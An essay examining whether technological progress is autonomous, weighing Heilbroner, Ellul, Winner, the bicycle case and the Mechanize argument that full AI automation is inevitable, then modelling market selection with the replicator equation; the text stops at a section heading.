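# Is Technological Progress Autonomous? Economic Selection and the Direction of AI Development

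## What does it mean to say that technology advances on its own?

The autonomy thesis is the claim that which technologies people develop, and in what order, does not depend on what anyone intends or chooses. It is a form of technological determinism, a family of views on which technology follows its own course, shapes society, or both. Philosophers, economists and historians argued over these views for much of the twentieth century, mostly using mills, power stations and bicycles as examples. Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. The start-up Mechanize, for example, has published an essay arguing that work will be fully automated whatever anyone decides. A good deal of AI policy is wasted effort if that is true, but if it is false, repeating it may persuade people to give up choices they still have.

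### Four claims under one name

"Technology advances on its own" can mean at least four things, and writers often slide from one to another:

- The order of inventions is fixed. Nuclear power could not have come before electricity.
- Competition fixes the direction. Of all the things engineers could build next, firms and armies will build the ones that pay or win.
- No society can refuse a useful technology, at least not for long, because rivals who adopt it will overtake those who decline.
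- Technology determines social life. Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Inventions might come in a strict order while each society decides how far along to go. Competition might set the direction for countries that compete but leave a remote island free to opt out. A people could freely choose every one of its machines and still find that they had changed how it lived. Marx's claim is about what happens after a technology arrives. The subject here is the other three claims, about order, direction and refusal, which concern what determines which technologies arrive.

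### Autonomy without a will

Technological development is autonomous in the relevant sense if replacing the inventors, managers and ministers with others who have different hopes would still lead to much the same technologies, in much the same order. The comparison holds constant what people know, what materials cost and who competes with whom. This is a much weaker claim than that technology has plans of its own, which the word "autonomous" suggests and which critics have found easy to attack.

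A market price behaves like this. People produce it by buying and selling, but nobody chooses it, and it is much more sensitive to what many people do together than to what any one farmer wants. Suppose that a 1% fall in the supply of wheat raises the price by 2%, and that one farmer grows a ten-thousandth of the crop. If that farmer burns the whole harvest in protest at low prices, supply falls by 0.01% and the price rises by 0.02%, too little for buyers to notice. If a tenth of all growers, with farms of the same size, burned theirs too, the price would rise by about 20%, and a government could move it further with a tax or a quota.

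A statement of the autonomy thesis has to specify whose intentions could differ without changing how technology advances: one inventor's, one company's, one government's, or everyone's at once. The thesis is easy to believe about a single inventor and very hard to believe about all governments acting together. Most of the disagreement is about cases in between, such as a single company or government.

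Economists use three terms to explain such outcomes. An incentive is anything that makes an action pay more or cost less for the person who takes it. Selection pressure is the tendency of competition to spread designs, firms or practices that earn more and remove those that earn less. It affects even people who ignore incentives. A mill owner who keeps hand looms out of loyalty to the weavers may lose customers to cheaper cloth and close. After a few years, every surviving mill may have power looms even though no owner changed his mind. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision, such as smoke from the mill drifting over the town. Selection pressure depends on what a firm earns, so it doesn't reflect the damage from the smoke until a law or tax makes the firm pay for it. A technology can therefore spread while doing more harm than good, even if nobody wanted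 the harm.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the autonomy thesis its most sweeping form in *The Technological Society*. His subject was "technique", meaning all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that have "absolute efficiency" for their time. Technique includes office routines and propaganda as much as engines. Ellul argued that it augments itself. Each new method makes others possible and creates problems that require still others, so the whole grows through countless small improvements by people who are not steering it. These people still make choices, but they choose whatever is most efficient, under a pressure that feels like necessity. Ellul later went as far as to write, in *The Technological System*, that technology depends only on itself and maps its own route.

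Ellul's claim that technique wins is close to true by definition if technique means the most efficient method. Efficiency also depends on the goal. A way of farming that saves labour, for example, may waste land. Ellul leaves open who or what determines whether a society tries to save labour or land.

*Autonomous Technology*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), traces the theme of technology out of control through two centuries of political thought. Its introduction supports a milder reading than commentators suggest when they group the book with Ellul's, as they tend to do. Winner wrote that people accepted the disruptions of new machinery as inevitable simply because no one bothered to ask whether there were other possibilities. People could end this kind of autonomy by paying attention, whereas one farmer cannot change the price of wheat by thinking about it.

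Winner also noticed that the word "technology" had come to cover much more over time. The Webster's dictionary of 1909 defined it as industrial science, the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. By 1961 the definition had become the totality of means that a people employs to provide itself with the objects of material culture, and Winner thought even this was too narrow for the way people were using the word. The more the word covers, the harder it is to say what would count as evidence that technology is or is not autonomous, so it is easier to make progress on the question by looking at particular machines.

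### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner uses particular machines to argue that technologies arrive in a fixed order, and his essay is still the clearest short defence of that claim. He believed that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society cannot reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant without mastering steam, or nuclear power without having lived through electricity.

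Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence. First, different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier. Second, technology makes few leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Third, technical progress seems broadly predictable, since many scientists would be willing to describe the world's general capabilities twenty-five or even fifty years ahead. Heilbroner did not consider this evidence proof, and the third point is the weakest because scientists' willingness to make forecasts does not show that the forecasts are accurate.

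Heilbroner's two underlying reasons are better. The first is knowledge, since people can hardly build what lies beyond the general understanding of their time. The second is what he called material competence. Hero of Alexandria designed a steam engine in antiquity, as a toy. An engine that does useful work needs large iron cylinders, cast accurately enough for a piston to fit, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled with that fit in the eighteenth century. One capable workshop is not enough either, because many industries have to adjust their own products to the new machine. That takes specialised trades and a large stock of capital, which both build up slowly. Heilbroner described Charles Babbage's calculating machine as "born too soon".

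These reasons show that some inventions must wait for others, but not that technology can follow only one path. Many histories remain possible, because two inventions that do not depend on each other can come in either order, or one of them may never be invented. The seat belt, for example, does not require a combustion engine, so someone could have designed it before the car. Prerequisites also set only the earliest date for an invention. About seventeen centuries separate Hero's toy from Watt's engine, and the need for good cylinders explains only part of that gap, because someone also had to want them.

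Heilbroner granted that some societies pursue invention and others do not, and that incentives steer it towards war, farming or industry. His example is the system of interchangeable parts, in which components are made so uniformly that any one fits any machine. It was developed first in France and then independently in England, but it did not last in either country, because governments were not interested and the market gave no incentive to adopt it. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner therefore thought that the general level of technology advances in a fixed order, but not that its uses follow a fixed direction.

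He also argued that technology feels autonomous because, once markets govern which inventions people make and which ones spread, technical change reaches everyone as an impersonal force, "as indifferent as it is imperious". He concluded that technological determinism is a problem of one historical period, in which societies have released the forces of technical change but still have only rudimentary means of guiding it. On this view, technology's autonomy comes from an institution, the lightly governed market, and technology would be less autonomous in a society that governed its markets differently.

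### The bicycle

Sociologists in the 1980s challenged the idea of a single path directly, by reconstructing how particular machines came to look the way they do. The best-known case is the bicycle, from Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984).

Pinch and Bijker pointed out that nobody living through the bicycle's early development could have seen the path that the usual history describes. That history runs from the high-wheeled penny-farthing of the 1870s, through Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a chain drive to the rear wheel, to the modern low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, and it treats every other design as a curiosity. Several safer versions of the high-wheeler, including the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885), were serious rivals at the time, and manufacturers sold some of them. The Bicyclette, the supposed ancestor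 of the modern bicycle, failed commercially.

Pinch and Bijker explained which bicycle designs survived by looking at the groups to whom the bicycle mattered. They argued that a feature is a problem only if some group sees it as one. The riders of the high-wheeler were "young men of means and nerve" who wanted sport, and they liked its height and speed. Women, whom convention confined to tricycles, could hardly use it. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later summary of the method, treats the high-wheeler as two different artefacts, the Macho machine and the Unsafe machine. Another group, the anti-cyclists, threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. Demands for speed conflicted with demands for safety, and not every solution was technical. A change in attitudes to women wearing trousers, for example, would also have removed a difficulty.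 Pinch and Bijker therefore described the invention of the safety bicycle as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898. By the end of it, everyone took low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres for granted.

The university teaching notes *The Social Construction* describe how the air tyre became standard on bicycles. Dunlop thought it was the best answer to vibration, but most people found it ugly and impractical, and sport cyclists did not mind vibration. The sport cyclists came round when air tyres proved to make bicycles faster, and the tyre became standard for its speed, although it had been designed to reduce vibration.

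Supporters of the autonomy thesis can also cite this case, since the faster tyre won. But speed mattered because one group of riders cared about racing. Selection always needs a standard of success, and here people supplied it. The case does not establish that a different bicycle could have won in the end. It is easier to show that many designs were competing in 1885 than to show that one of the losers would have lasted if other people had judged them.

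Klein and Kleinman (2002) pointed out another gap in the method in *The Social Construction of Technology*. They objected that it treats society as a set of groups with equal standing, all present at the negotiation. It describes the winning group's success without explaining why that group had the power to win, and it can miss groups that never took part. They wanted researchers to study the "rules of play" that give some actors more resources than others. Competition between firms is one such set of rules, so studying them brings selection pressure back into the explanation.

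### Close up and far away

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has tried to recognize the merits of both sides. He classified determinist claims in 2015 and reviewed them in a February 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In "technological politics", people pursue political goals through design, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that let cavalry reach riots quickly. "Technological momentum" is the inertia of a system once people have invested in it. For example, a city built around the car is hard to make walkable again. Dafoe took from Winner the idea of a "sea of unintended consequences", in which each new technology changes society in ways nobody planned. He also included long-run trends, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, that seem to persist whoever is in charge.

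Only the trends give the autonomy thesis much support. Technological politics nearly contradicts it, since somebody planned those boulevards for a purpose. Momentum means that early choices constrain later ones, which assumes that people had choices to make early on. A society that is repeatedly surprised is not in control, but its course is not fixed either.

Dafoe's main point is that what scholars conclude about technology depends on the scale they study. Those who study individual decisions, through interviews and archives, tend to conclude that people shape technology. Those who study centuries and whole civilisations tend to find patterns that no individual could have altered. He compares them to people studying the sea, some of whom have shown that wind makes waves and others that thrown rocks do. If someone then reports that the water everywhere rises and falls with the position of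 the Moon, the others would be wrong to dismiss the report just because nobody can see the Moon touching the water. Dafoe grants that whoever reports such a pattern still faces the challenge of finding a mechanism, and he proposes military and economic competition.

The bicycle is a good example. In the 1880s, many designs were still possible. An observer two centuries later would mainly see that a cheap machine for travelling by road under one's own power appeared in the industrial countries in the late nineteenth century, and would hardly notice the disputes over wheel size. However, this distant view mostly shows the technologies that survived, which look inevitable whether they were or not.

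Constructivists also have a practical worry, that talk of inevitability keeps citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe worries that reformers with a naive idea of what is possible will put their effort where the system resists just as strongly. Which worry applies to AI depends partly on the time span. Companies and governments expect their decisions about AI to have effects within years or a couple of decades, and a pattern that holds over centuries is weak evidence about so short a period. The safety bicycle's design took nineteen years to settle. Competition eliminated most rival designs in that time, but the period was short enough that it still mattered who was judging them.

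## What is the argument that AI's future is already fixed?

The patterns that Dafoe describes hold over centuries. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, find the same kind of pattern in the choice AI companies now face between building agents that take over entire jobs and building tools that help people do them. They call this a false choice. They argue that agents that fully replace human labour are certain to come because they will be far more useful than tools, so a company can only choose between hastening them and waiting for others to build them.

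All three writers came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, according to Fortune. The three left to start Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it isn't evidence against it.

### The stream and the valley

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rejecting the common image of a ship's captain who picks a destination and steers round the storms. The water follows the path of least resistance to the valley floor. The shape of the ground stands for "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". People can put barriers in the way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but they argue that this only delays the water. For AI, the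 valley floor is an economy in which machines do virtually all the work.

Comparing technological progress to water running downhill assumes that economic incentives are fixed, but taxes and laws help determine what is profitable. The comparison also assumes that every path leads to the same outcome. If two outcomes were possible, a small intervention when development could go either way could decide which one occurred.

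In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts a good deal of technological determinism but points out that plenty of water has not reached the sea. Some lies in mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, a long enough delay in a technology's development could matter more to the people living through it than the eventual outcome.

### The argument step by step

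The essay does not number its steps, but its argument runs like this:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, and this fixes the order in which they appear.
2. Once the prerequisites of an invention exist, someone soon makes it.
3. Societies cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, though they may delay it.
4. AI that fully replaces human labour has such advantages over AI that assists workers.
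5. So people will automate virtually all work, whatever anyone chooses now.
6. Full automation is desirable, because its benefits will probably far exceed its costs.
7. So people should hasten it.

The first five steps are a forecast and the last two a recommendation. Someone could accept the forecast and dread it.

**Prerequisites.** Barnett and colleagues use "tech tree", a term from strategy games, for the chart of which inventions depend on which. For example, nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. As with Heilbroner's mills, these dependencies rule out some orders and permit others. If ten inventions all depend on one earlier discovery but not on each other, people could make them in 3,628,800 different orders. The tree therefore can't determine the order by itself. In this argument, economic and military advantage selects among the available branches.

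Besides cases of multiple discovery, Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4 as an invention that came soon after it became possible. OpenAI trained the language model in 2022. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power for such a model existed only from about 2020.

If inventions follow this promptly, one inventor's refusal achieves little. Suppose that twenty groups are working independently on the same invention and that each has a 10% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. If one group gives up, the chance is still about 86%. With only two groups, one withdrawal would cut the chance from 19% to 10%. If every group stopped, the chance would be zero, and prompt invention doesn't show that they couldn't all stop.

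The argument against collective refusal is that a country that rejects a powerful technology falls behind those that adopt it. Even a government that dislikes the technology then has a reason to get it before its rivals do, and a ban lasts only as long as every capable country keeps to it. Barnett and colleagues limit this claim to technologies whose advantages are overwhelming, arrive quickly and have no good substitute. This excludes nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, whose benefits would take decades to arrive.

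In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago, the co-founder of another start-up, points out that this claim is much narrower than their opening one, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. If only overwhelming technologies are inescapable, societies may have a choice about many others. He also calls the position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up had no decisive advantage. This objection holds if the only evidence of a small advantage is that people gave the technology up, but not if someone estimates the advantage beforehand, in money or military strength, and then looks at what societies did. Barnett and colleagues suggest reasonable criteria for such a test, but they don't say how quick or how large an advantage has to be.

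Barnett and colleagues base their case for full automation on a comparison of two ways to clean rooms. One is to give a human cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish. The other is to build a humanoid robot that does the whole job alone. However good the equipment is, someone has to be in the room to use it, so the number of cleaners limits how many rooms can be cleaned at once. A factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once without human cleaners.

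A hypothetical hotel chain shows the strength of this argument. It has 100 cleaners who each clean two rooms an hour, for a total of 200. Equipment that doubles their speed raises the total to 400, and after that the chain needs still better equipment or more people. Now suppose a robot cleans only one room an hour, half as many as a cleaner without the new equipment. A thousand robots still clean 1,000 rooms an hour, and another thousand would double that. If the robots are cheap enough per room, the chain can expand as fast as the factory can build them, without having to find and train staff, even though each robot is slower than a person.

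Barnett and colleagues extend this reasoning to virtually every job, on the grounds that a machine could in principle perform any task. Their argument fails without that premise. They argue that a nation without AI would quickly fall far behind, but a nation that rejected full automation could still have excellent AI tools. The argument therefore works only if the room-cleaning example also shows that robots have an overwhelming advantage over tools.

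For the argument to hold, full automation must also gain its lead over good tools quickly. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, and to replace them only in the long run. This fits their claim about quick advantages if the gains come soon after the machines start to work well. If the lead takes several decades to build, full automation begins to resemble cloning as they describe it.

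### What "inevitable" leaves open

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than the essay's title suggests. Barnett and colleagues describe the future as fixed only "to a first approximation", and they set no limit on how long a delay could last. Full automation in either 2035 or 2085 would fit their forecast. It would also fit whether the machines belonged to a few companies or to the public, and whether or not people could switch them off.

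Keller compares this with the end of the British Empire, which was too expensive for a country of Britain's size to run. On this view, America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, but in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes. A forecast of independence would have been correct in each case, but it would have left out most of what the people living there needed to know.

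Even if full automation were inevitable, that would be a reason to prepare for it, not to hasten it. The case for hastening it depends on the separate claim that it is desirable. Barnett and colleagues make that claim, predicting medical cures, material abundance and an unprecedented age of invention. But to support their recommendation, they need to show that automation is better sooner than later. Even if its eventual effects are good, automation could go better if laws and safety research have time to catch up. Keller complains that the essay covers the benefits in a paragraph and a half, with no evidence.

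The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable. Drago asks why an inevitable future needs recruits, and points to Karl Marx, who thought history guaranteed a revolution and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. A consistent answer is that recruits can affect when that future arrives but not what it will be. But if engineers can speed it up by joining, other people may be able to delay it.

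### Earlier versions of the argument

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) had already made a more careful claim about where technology ends up, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, as long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". If researchers neglect some capability, general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making it easier to reach, until even a tiny effort is enough, so the argument does not depend on competition.

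Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, which it might not, for instance if civilisation collapses.

Bostrom's conjecture gives the Mechanize argument much less support than it might seem to. It doesn't specify when or in what order capabilities will be obtained, and Bostrom allowed that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have happened at a very different time or not at all. He also noted that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The conjecture could therefore be true even if people knew how to automate every job but still did many of them themselves. Barnett and colleagues predict that people will use the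 technology, and to support that they also need to argue that competition will lead people to adopt it.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly comes closer to their view in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010). He argues that the general idea of an invention is inevitable once the supporting technology exists, but its particular form is not. For example, the electric incandescent light bulb was inevitable, but its design as a coil of tungsten in an oval vacuum bulb was not. In Kelly's view, an idea becomes less inevitable and more open to human choice as it becomes more specific.

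In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly separates two meanings of "inevitable". In the weak sense, an invention only has to exist once, as almost anything that can be built will. In the strong sense, it has to come into general use, with a momentum that passing social preferences can't divert. AT&T showed a working picture phone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and then sold the service, but it never had more than about 500 subscribers and the company cancelled it ten years later. When Kelly wrote the post, some 45 years after the fair, video calls by computer were free but he found that few people bothered to make them. Such calls have since become routine, so an observer today would judge the picture phone's inevitability differently from an observer in 1974.

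The argument by Barnett and colleagues requires the strong sense, because fully automating one office would not fully automate the economy. It also requires the difference between agents and tools to be part of the general idea of AI. If the inevitable idea is only "machines that can do mental work", then whether those machines replace people or assist them could be a matter of form, like the shape of the bulb. Kelly's framework allows for this possibility. Its three forces are the structure of physics and technology, the accumulated weight of past inventions, and society's collective choices.

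The British philosopher Nick Land leaves much less room for choice. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit, in which each change amplifies the next, as when industry enlarges trade and trade pays for more industry. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to correct any drift from a set temperature. Land writes that the process "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". In *Teleoplexy*, he treats technology and economics as two sides of one process of capital accumulation, so it makes little sense to ask which drives the other.

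Unlike the stream, which comes to rest on the valley floor, runaway feedback has no resting point. Land also gives no reason to welcome the process, which he describes as nihilistic. But one of his points would strengthen the Mechanize argument. Deliberation takes time, and if events keep speeding up, institutions that could have refused a technology may still be discussing it when it arrives. This would make collective refusal harder even if everyone wanted it.

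### How people in frontier labs put it

Some leaders of the companies building AI accept parts of this argument. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) said that he saw no technical obstacles ahead and that the technology was "broadly unencumbered", provided people gave it the resources it needs. He described AI as more like something grown than made, in that developers set up the right conditions and get something more complex than they could have designed.

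Clark's proviso about resources matters because investors and governments can decide whether to supply them. He put the resources at tens of billions of dollars for 2025 and expected hundreds of billions the following year. Further progress is possible if there are no technical obstacles, but it takes competition or some other pressure to make it unavoidable. Clark didn't treat the outcome as settled either. He said the rest of the world deserved a vote, and he urged the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, child safety and misaligned systems.

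Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has come closer to saying that nobody can stop AI. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that someone will find it wherever there is enough data and computing power, and that authoritarian states would carry on if companies in democracies stopped. Both reasons match steps in the Mechanize argument. By September he was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, although he expected progress would still seem fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size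 of the risk depends on how people build and govern it.

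## In what sense does an economy perform gradient descent?

Water running downhill behaves much like gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to train neural networks. Barnett and colleagues never use the term for their stream, but other writers have applied it to economies. *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, an online essay, describes a market out of equilibrium as "an unusual variant of gradient descent", in which firms use local information to move roughly downhill. That claim concerns how markets adjust prices and production, not which technologies people invent. Sharma's essay on globalisation and innovation also uses the term in its title, *Universal Gradient Descent*. *Technological progress* (2021), a blog post that borrows from the writer J. Storrs Hall, describes technology as expanding over a terrain that is steep where progress is hard. The slope there represents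 difficulty, whereas the argument that AI's future is fixed depends on a slope that represents profit.

These comparisons are loose. *A market is a neural network*, another online essay, acknowledges that it leaves out capital, public goods, externalities and the question of whether satisfying consumers resembles maximising any well-defined function. Kellogg (2021) observes that most computer science students learn gradient methods through metaphors and heroic tales, and counts these among the "mythic scaffolding" of an economy built on data. Describing an economy as moving along a slope can make an outcome seem settled before anyone has explained what the slope consists of, so it helps to write the model down.

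### One step downhill

Gradient descent looks for a low value of some quantity f that depends on a number x. At each step, the computer works out the slope at the current x, written f′(x), and moves x a little way in the direction that lowers f:

new x = x − η × f′(x)

The Greek letter η (eta) is the step size. If f(x) = x², the slope is 2x. At x = 10 the slope is 20, so a step size of 0.1 lowers x by 2, to 8. The next two steps take it to 6.4 and 5.12, and it keeps approaching the minimum at zero. With a step size of 1.1, x would jump from 10 to −12 and then to 14.4, getting further from the minimum each time. In a large neural network, f measures the network's errors and depends on billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but the rule is the same. Engineers usually estimate the slope from a small random sample of the data, which adds noise to each step.

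Two processes in an economy resemble gradient descent. Engineers change a design bit by bit and keep the profitable changes, and customers and investors shift their money among existing designs.

| | Training a neural network | Improving a design | Shifting sales among designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The network's adjustable numbers | The features of the design | Each design's share of the market |
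| Height | Size of the errors | Cost or lost profit | Average growth rate, with the sign reversed |
| Slope | Effect of a small change in one number | Saving from a small change in one feature | How much faster one design grows than another |
| Step size | A number that engineers set | How much each new version differs from the last | How quickly customers and capital move |
| Noise | Random samples of data | Lucky and unlucky trials | Strikes, fashions and accidents |

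The economic landscape, in which each point is a possible technology and profitable designs lie in valleys, is a picture of how designs improve. How sales shift between designs is easier to describe exactly, and this shift can happen without anyone looking ahead.

### Selection without foresight

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that maximising profits cannot guide a firm when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and nobody can know beforehand which action will earn the most. He proposed looking at results instead of motives, since the firms that survive are those that make a profit, whatever their managers were trying to do.

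Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, although no traveller planned anything. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can drive on, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed route.

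His example of wages applies directly to automation. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, but the survey answers would not explain why.

This kind of selection is weaker than it sounds, because a firm only has to beat its actual competitors. As Alchian put it, the prize in a race goes to the fastest runner even if all of them loaf. Survival isn't good evidence of merit either, since a firm or a design that has lasted a century may have been lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players are level again. After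 ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years.

Alchian did not deny that people plan. He started with pure chance and then added imitation, innovation and trial and error, which he compared to heredity and mutation in biology. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, concluding that selection makes it safe to treat firms as if they maximised profits. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls testing that claim in his doctoral thesis with simple models of an industry. He found that whether selection produced profit maximisation depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

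Winter and the economist Richard Nelson later wrote *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the best-known work in this tradition. They drew on studies which had found that managers of large firms set prices and output by following standard procedures instead of comparing all the options. In *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, Nelson and Winter (2002) describe firms' behaviour as a matter of skills and routines shaped by learning and selection. A firm can only choose among things it knows how to do, and that depends on its history. Winter therefore distinguishes seeking profit, which firms do, from maximising it, which would require a complete list of the possibilities. A firm's situation differs in this way from that of a stream running downhill, because the whole slope under the stream already exists.

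### The replicator equation

Biologists and game theorists have an exact model of selection, the replicator equation. A replicator is anything that copies itself or that others copy, such as a gene, a business routine or an AI model that customers keep using. Here the replicator is a design, and its "fitness" is the growth rate of its sales.

Let Pᵢ be the sales of design i and fᵢ its growth rate, so that dPᵢ/dt = fᵢPᵢ. Let pᵢ be its share of the market, which is Pᵢ divided by total sales. Total sales grow at the average rate m = Σ pᵢfᵢ, where Σ means adding up over all the designs. A design's share grows at its own rate minus the average rate, which gives the replicator equation:

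dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − m)

A design gains share if it grows faster than average and loses share if it grows more slowly. Now suppose that each fᵢ is constant. The average m can then change only because the shares change:

dm/dt = Σ fᵢ × dpᵢ/dt = Σ pᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − m) = Σ pᵢfᵢ² − m²

The last expression is the variance of the growth rates, a measure of how far they spread around their average. A variance can't be negative, so the average growth rate never falls, and it rises faster the more the rates differ. Baez (2021) proves this in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* as a special case of a claim that the statistician Ronald Fisher made about organisms in 1930.

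The replicator equation is also a form of gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, but only under an unusual measure of distance. Ordinarily, a rise in market share from 1% to 2% is the same distance as a rise from 50% to 51%. In the geometry that fits selection, a small change in share is about five times as long at 1% as at 50% when there are two designs. Harper (2009), in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, explains that the replicator equation follows the steepest route up a function in this geometry, provided that all the growth rates are slopes of that function. Constant growth rates meet that condition, and *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) derives the equation for this case from the gradient of average fitness. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) points out that the paths need not take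 the steepest way up on an ordinary plot of average fitness.

Selection and learning are similar enough that *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) proposes a single law for both. But they differ in a way that matters a great deal for technology, because the replicator equation keeps a design with a share of zero at zero. Harper calls the equation "non-innovative" for this reason. It describes how designs spread once someone has made them, but not which designs people make, so it can't by itself support the claim that inventions come in a fixed order.

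### Two designs

Suppose design A is software that does a clerk's whole job and design B is software that helps the clerk. Sales of A grow 1.5-fold a year and sales of B 1.2-fold, so the ratio of A to B grows 1.25-fold a year (1.5/1.2). If A starts with 10% of the market, its sales are one-ninth of B's. A reaches half the market when the ratio has grown 9-fold, which takes about 9.8 years (1.25^9.8 ≈ 9).

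Now suppose a court makes the sellers of A pay for their software's mistakes. They pass the cost on in higher prices, and A's growth drops to 1.15-fold a year. The ratio of A to B then shrinks by about 4% a year, so A never catches up.

| Year | A's share without liability | A's share with liability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 8% |
| 10 | 51% | 7% |
| 20 | 91% | 5% |

Selection works the same way in both cases. Customers buy what suits them, the faster-growing design gains share, and the average growth rate rises, as it must under the equation. Over the twenty years, it rises from 23% a year to 47% without liability, and from 19.5% towards 20% with liability. Sales figures alone would show the market moving steadily "downhill" in both cases, but towards opposite results.

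The first world isn't necessarily better just because it grows faster, since A's mistakes may be an unpriced externality, like the smoke from the mill.

If the court waits until year ten, A will already have half the market. Its share will then take about 52 years to fall back to 10%, because the new gap between the two growth rates is much smaller than the old one. For the share to fall as fast as it rose, liability would have to cut A's growth factor to 0.96, so that its sales shrank by 4% a year.

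### When the ground moves

The proof that average fitness always rises depended on constant growth rates. In real markets, what a design earns depends on what everyone else is selling. Baez shows that the change in average fitness then has a second part, the average change in the growth rates themselves:

dm/dt = variance + Σ pᵢ × dfᵢ/dt

The second part can be negative, and it can be larger than the variance. For example, suppose that firms grow by 10% a year if none of them advertises and by 6% if all of them do. A lone advertiser grows by 15%, and a lone non-advertiser grows by 2%. Advertisers grow faster whatever the mix, so advertising spreads until every firm does it, and average growth falls from 10% to 6%. Selection is working normally here, and it makes every firm worse off. A race dynamic has the same structure, in that each competitor would prefer that all slow down but none gains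 by slowing down alone.

Selection may also never settle. Suppose innovators pay for research, copiers imitate them cheaply, and discounters sell an old product at the lowest price. Copiers beat innovators, discounters beat copiers when there is little new to copy, and innovators beat discounters by winning their customers. Let each type's growth rate be the share of firms it beats minus the share that beat it. If half the firms are innovators, 30% are copiers and 20% are discounters, the growth rates are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Their variance is 0.04, so the average growth rate would be rising if each type's rate were constant. Instead, the average stays at zero, because one type's gain is always another's loss. The shares cycle, with copiers gaining first, then discounters, then innovators.

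More generally, *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) shows that average fitness can rise and fall around such a cycle while its average over time stays constant. This process can't be descent on a single fixed landscape, because something that always moves downhill can't return to where it started. Baez concludes only that differences in fitness cause change, not necessarily progress.

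A design's growth rate can also rise with its own share, as when people choose software because their colleagues use it, and this can lock in an early leader. How much these effects weaken the case for automation depends on how large the differences in growth rates are. If A grows faster than B whatever the mix of the two, A still takes over, and interactions affect only how quickly this happens and whether people end up better off. Barnett and colleagues' argument requires automation to have this kind of advantage.

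### Hills between the valleys

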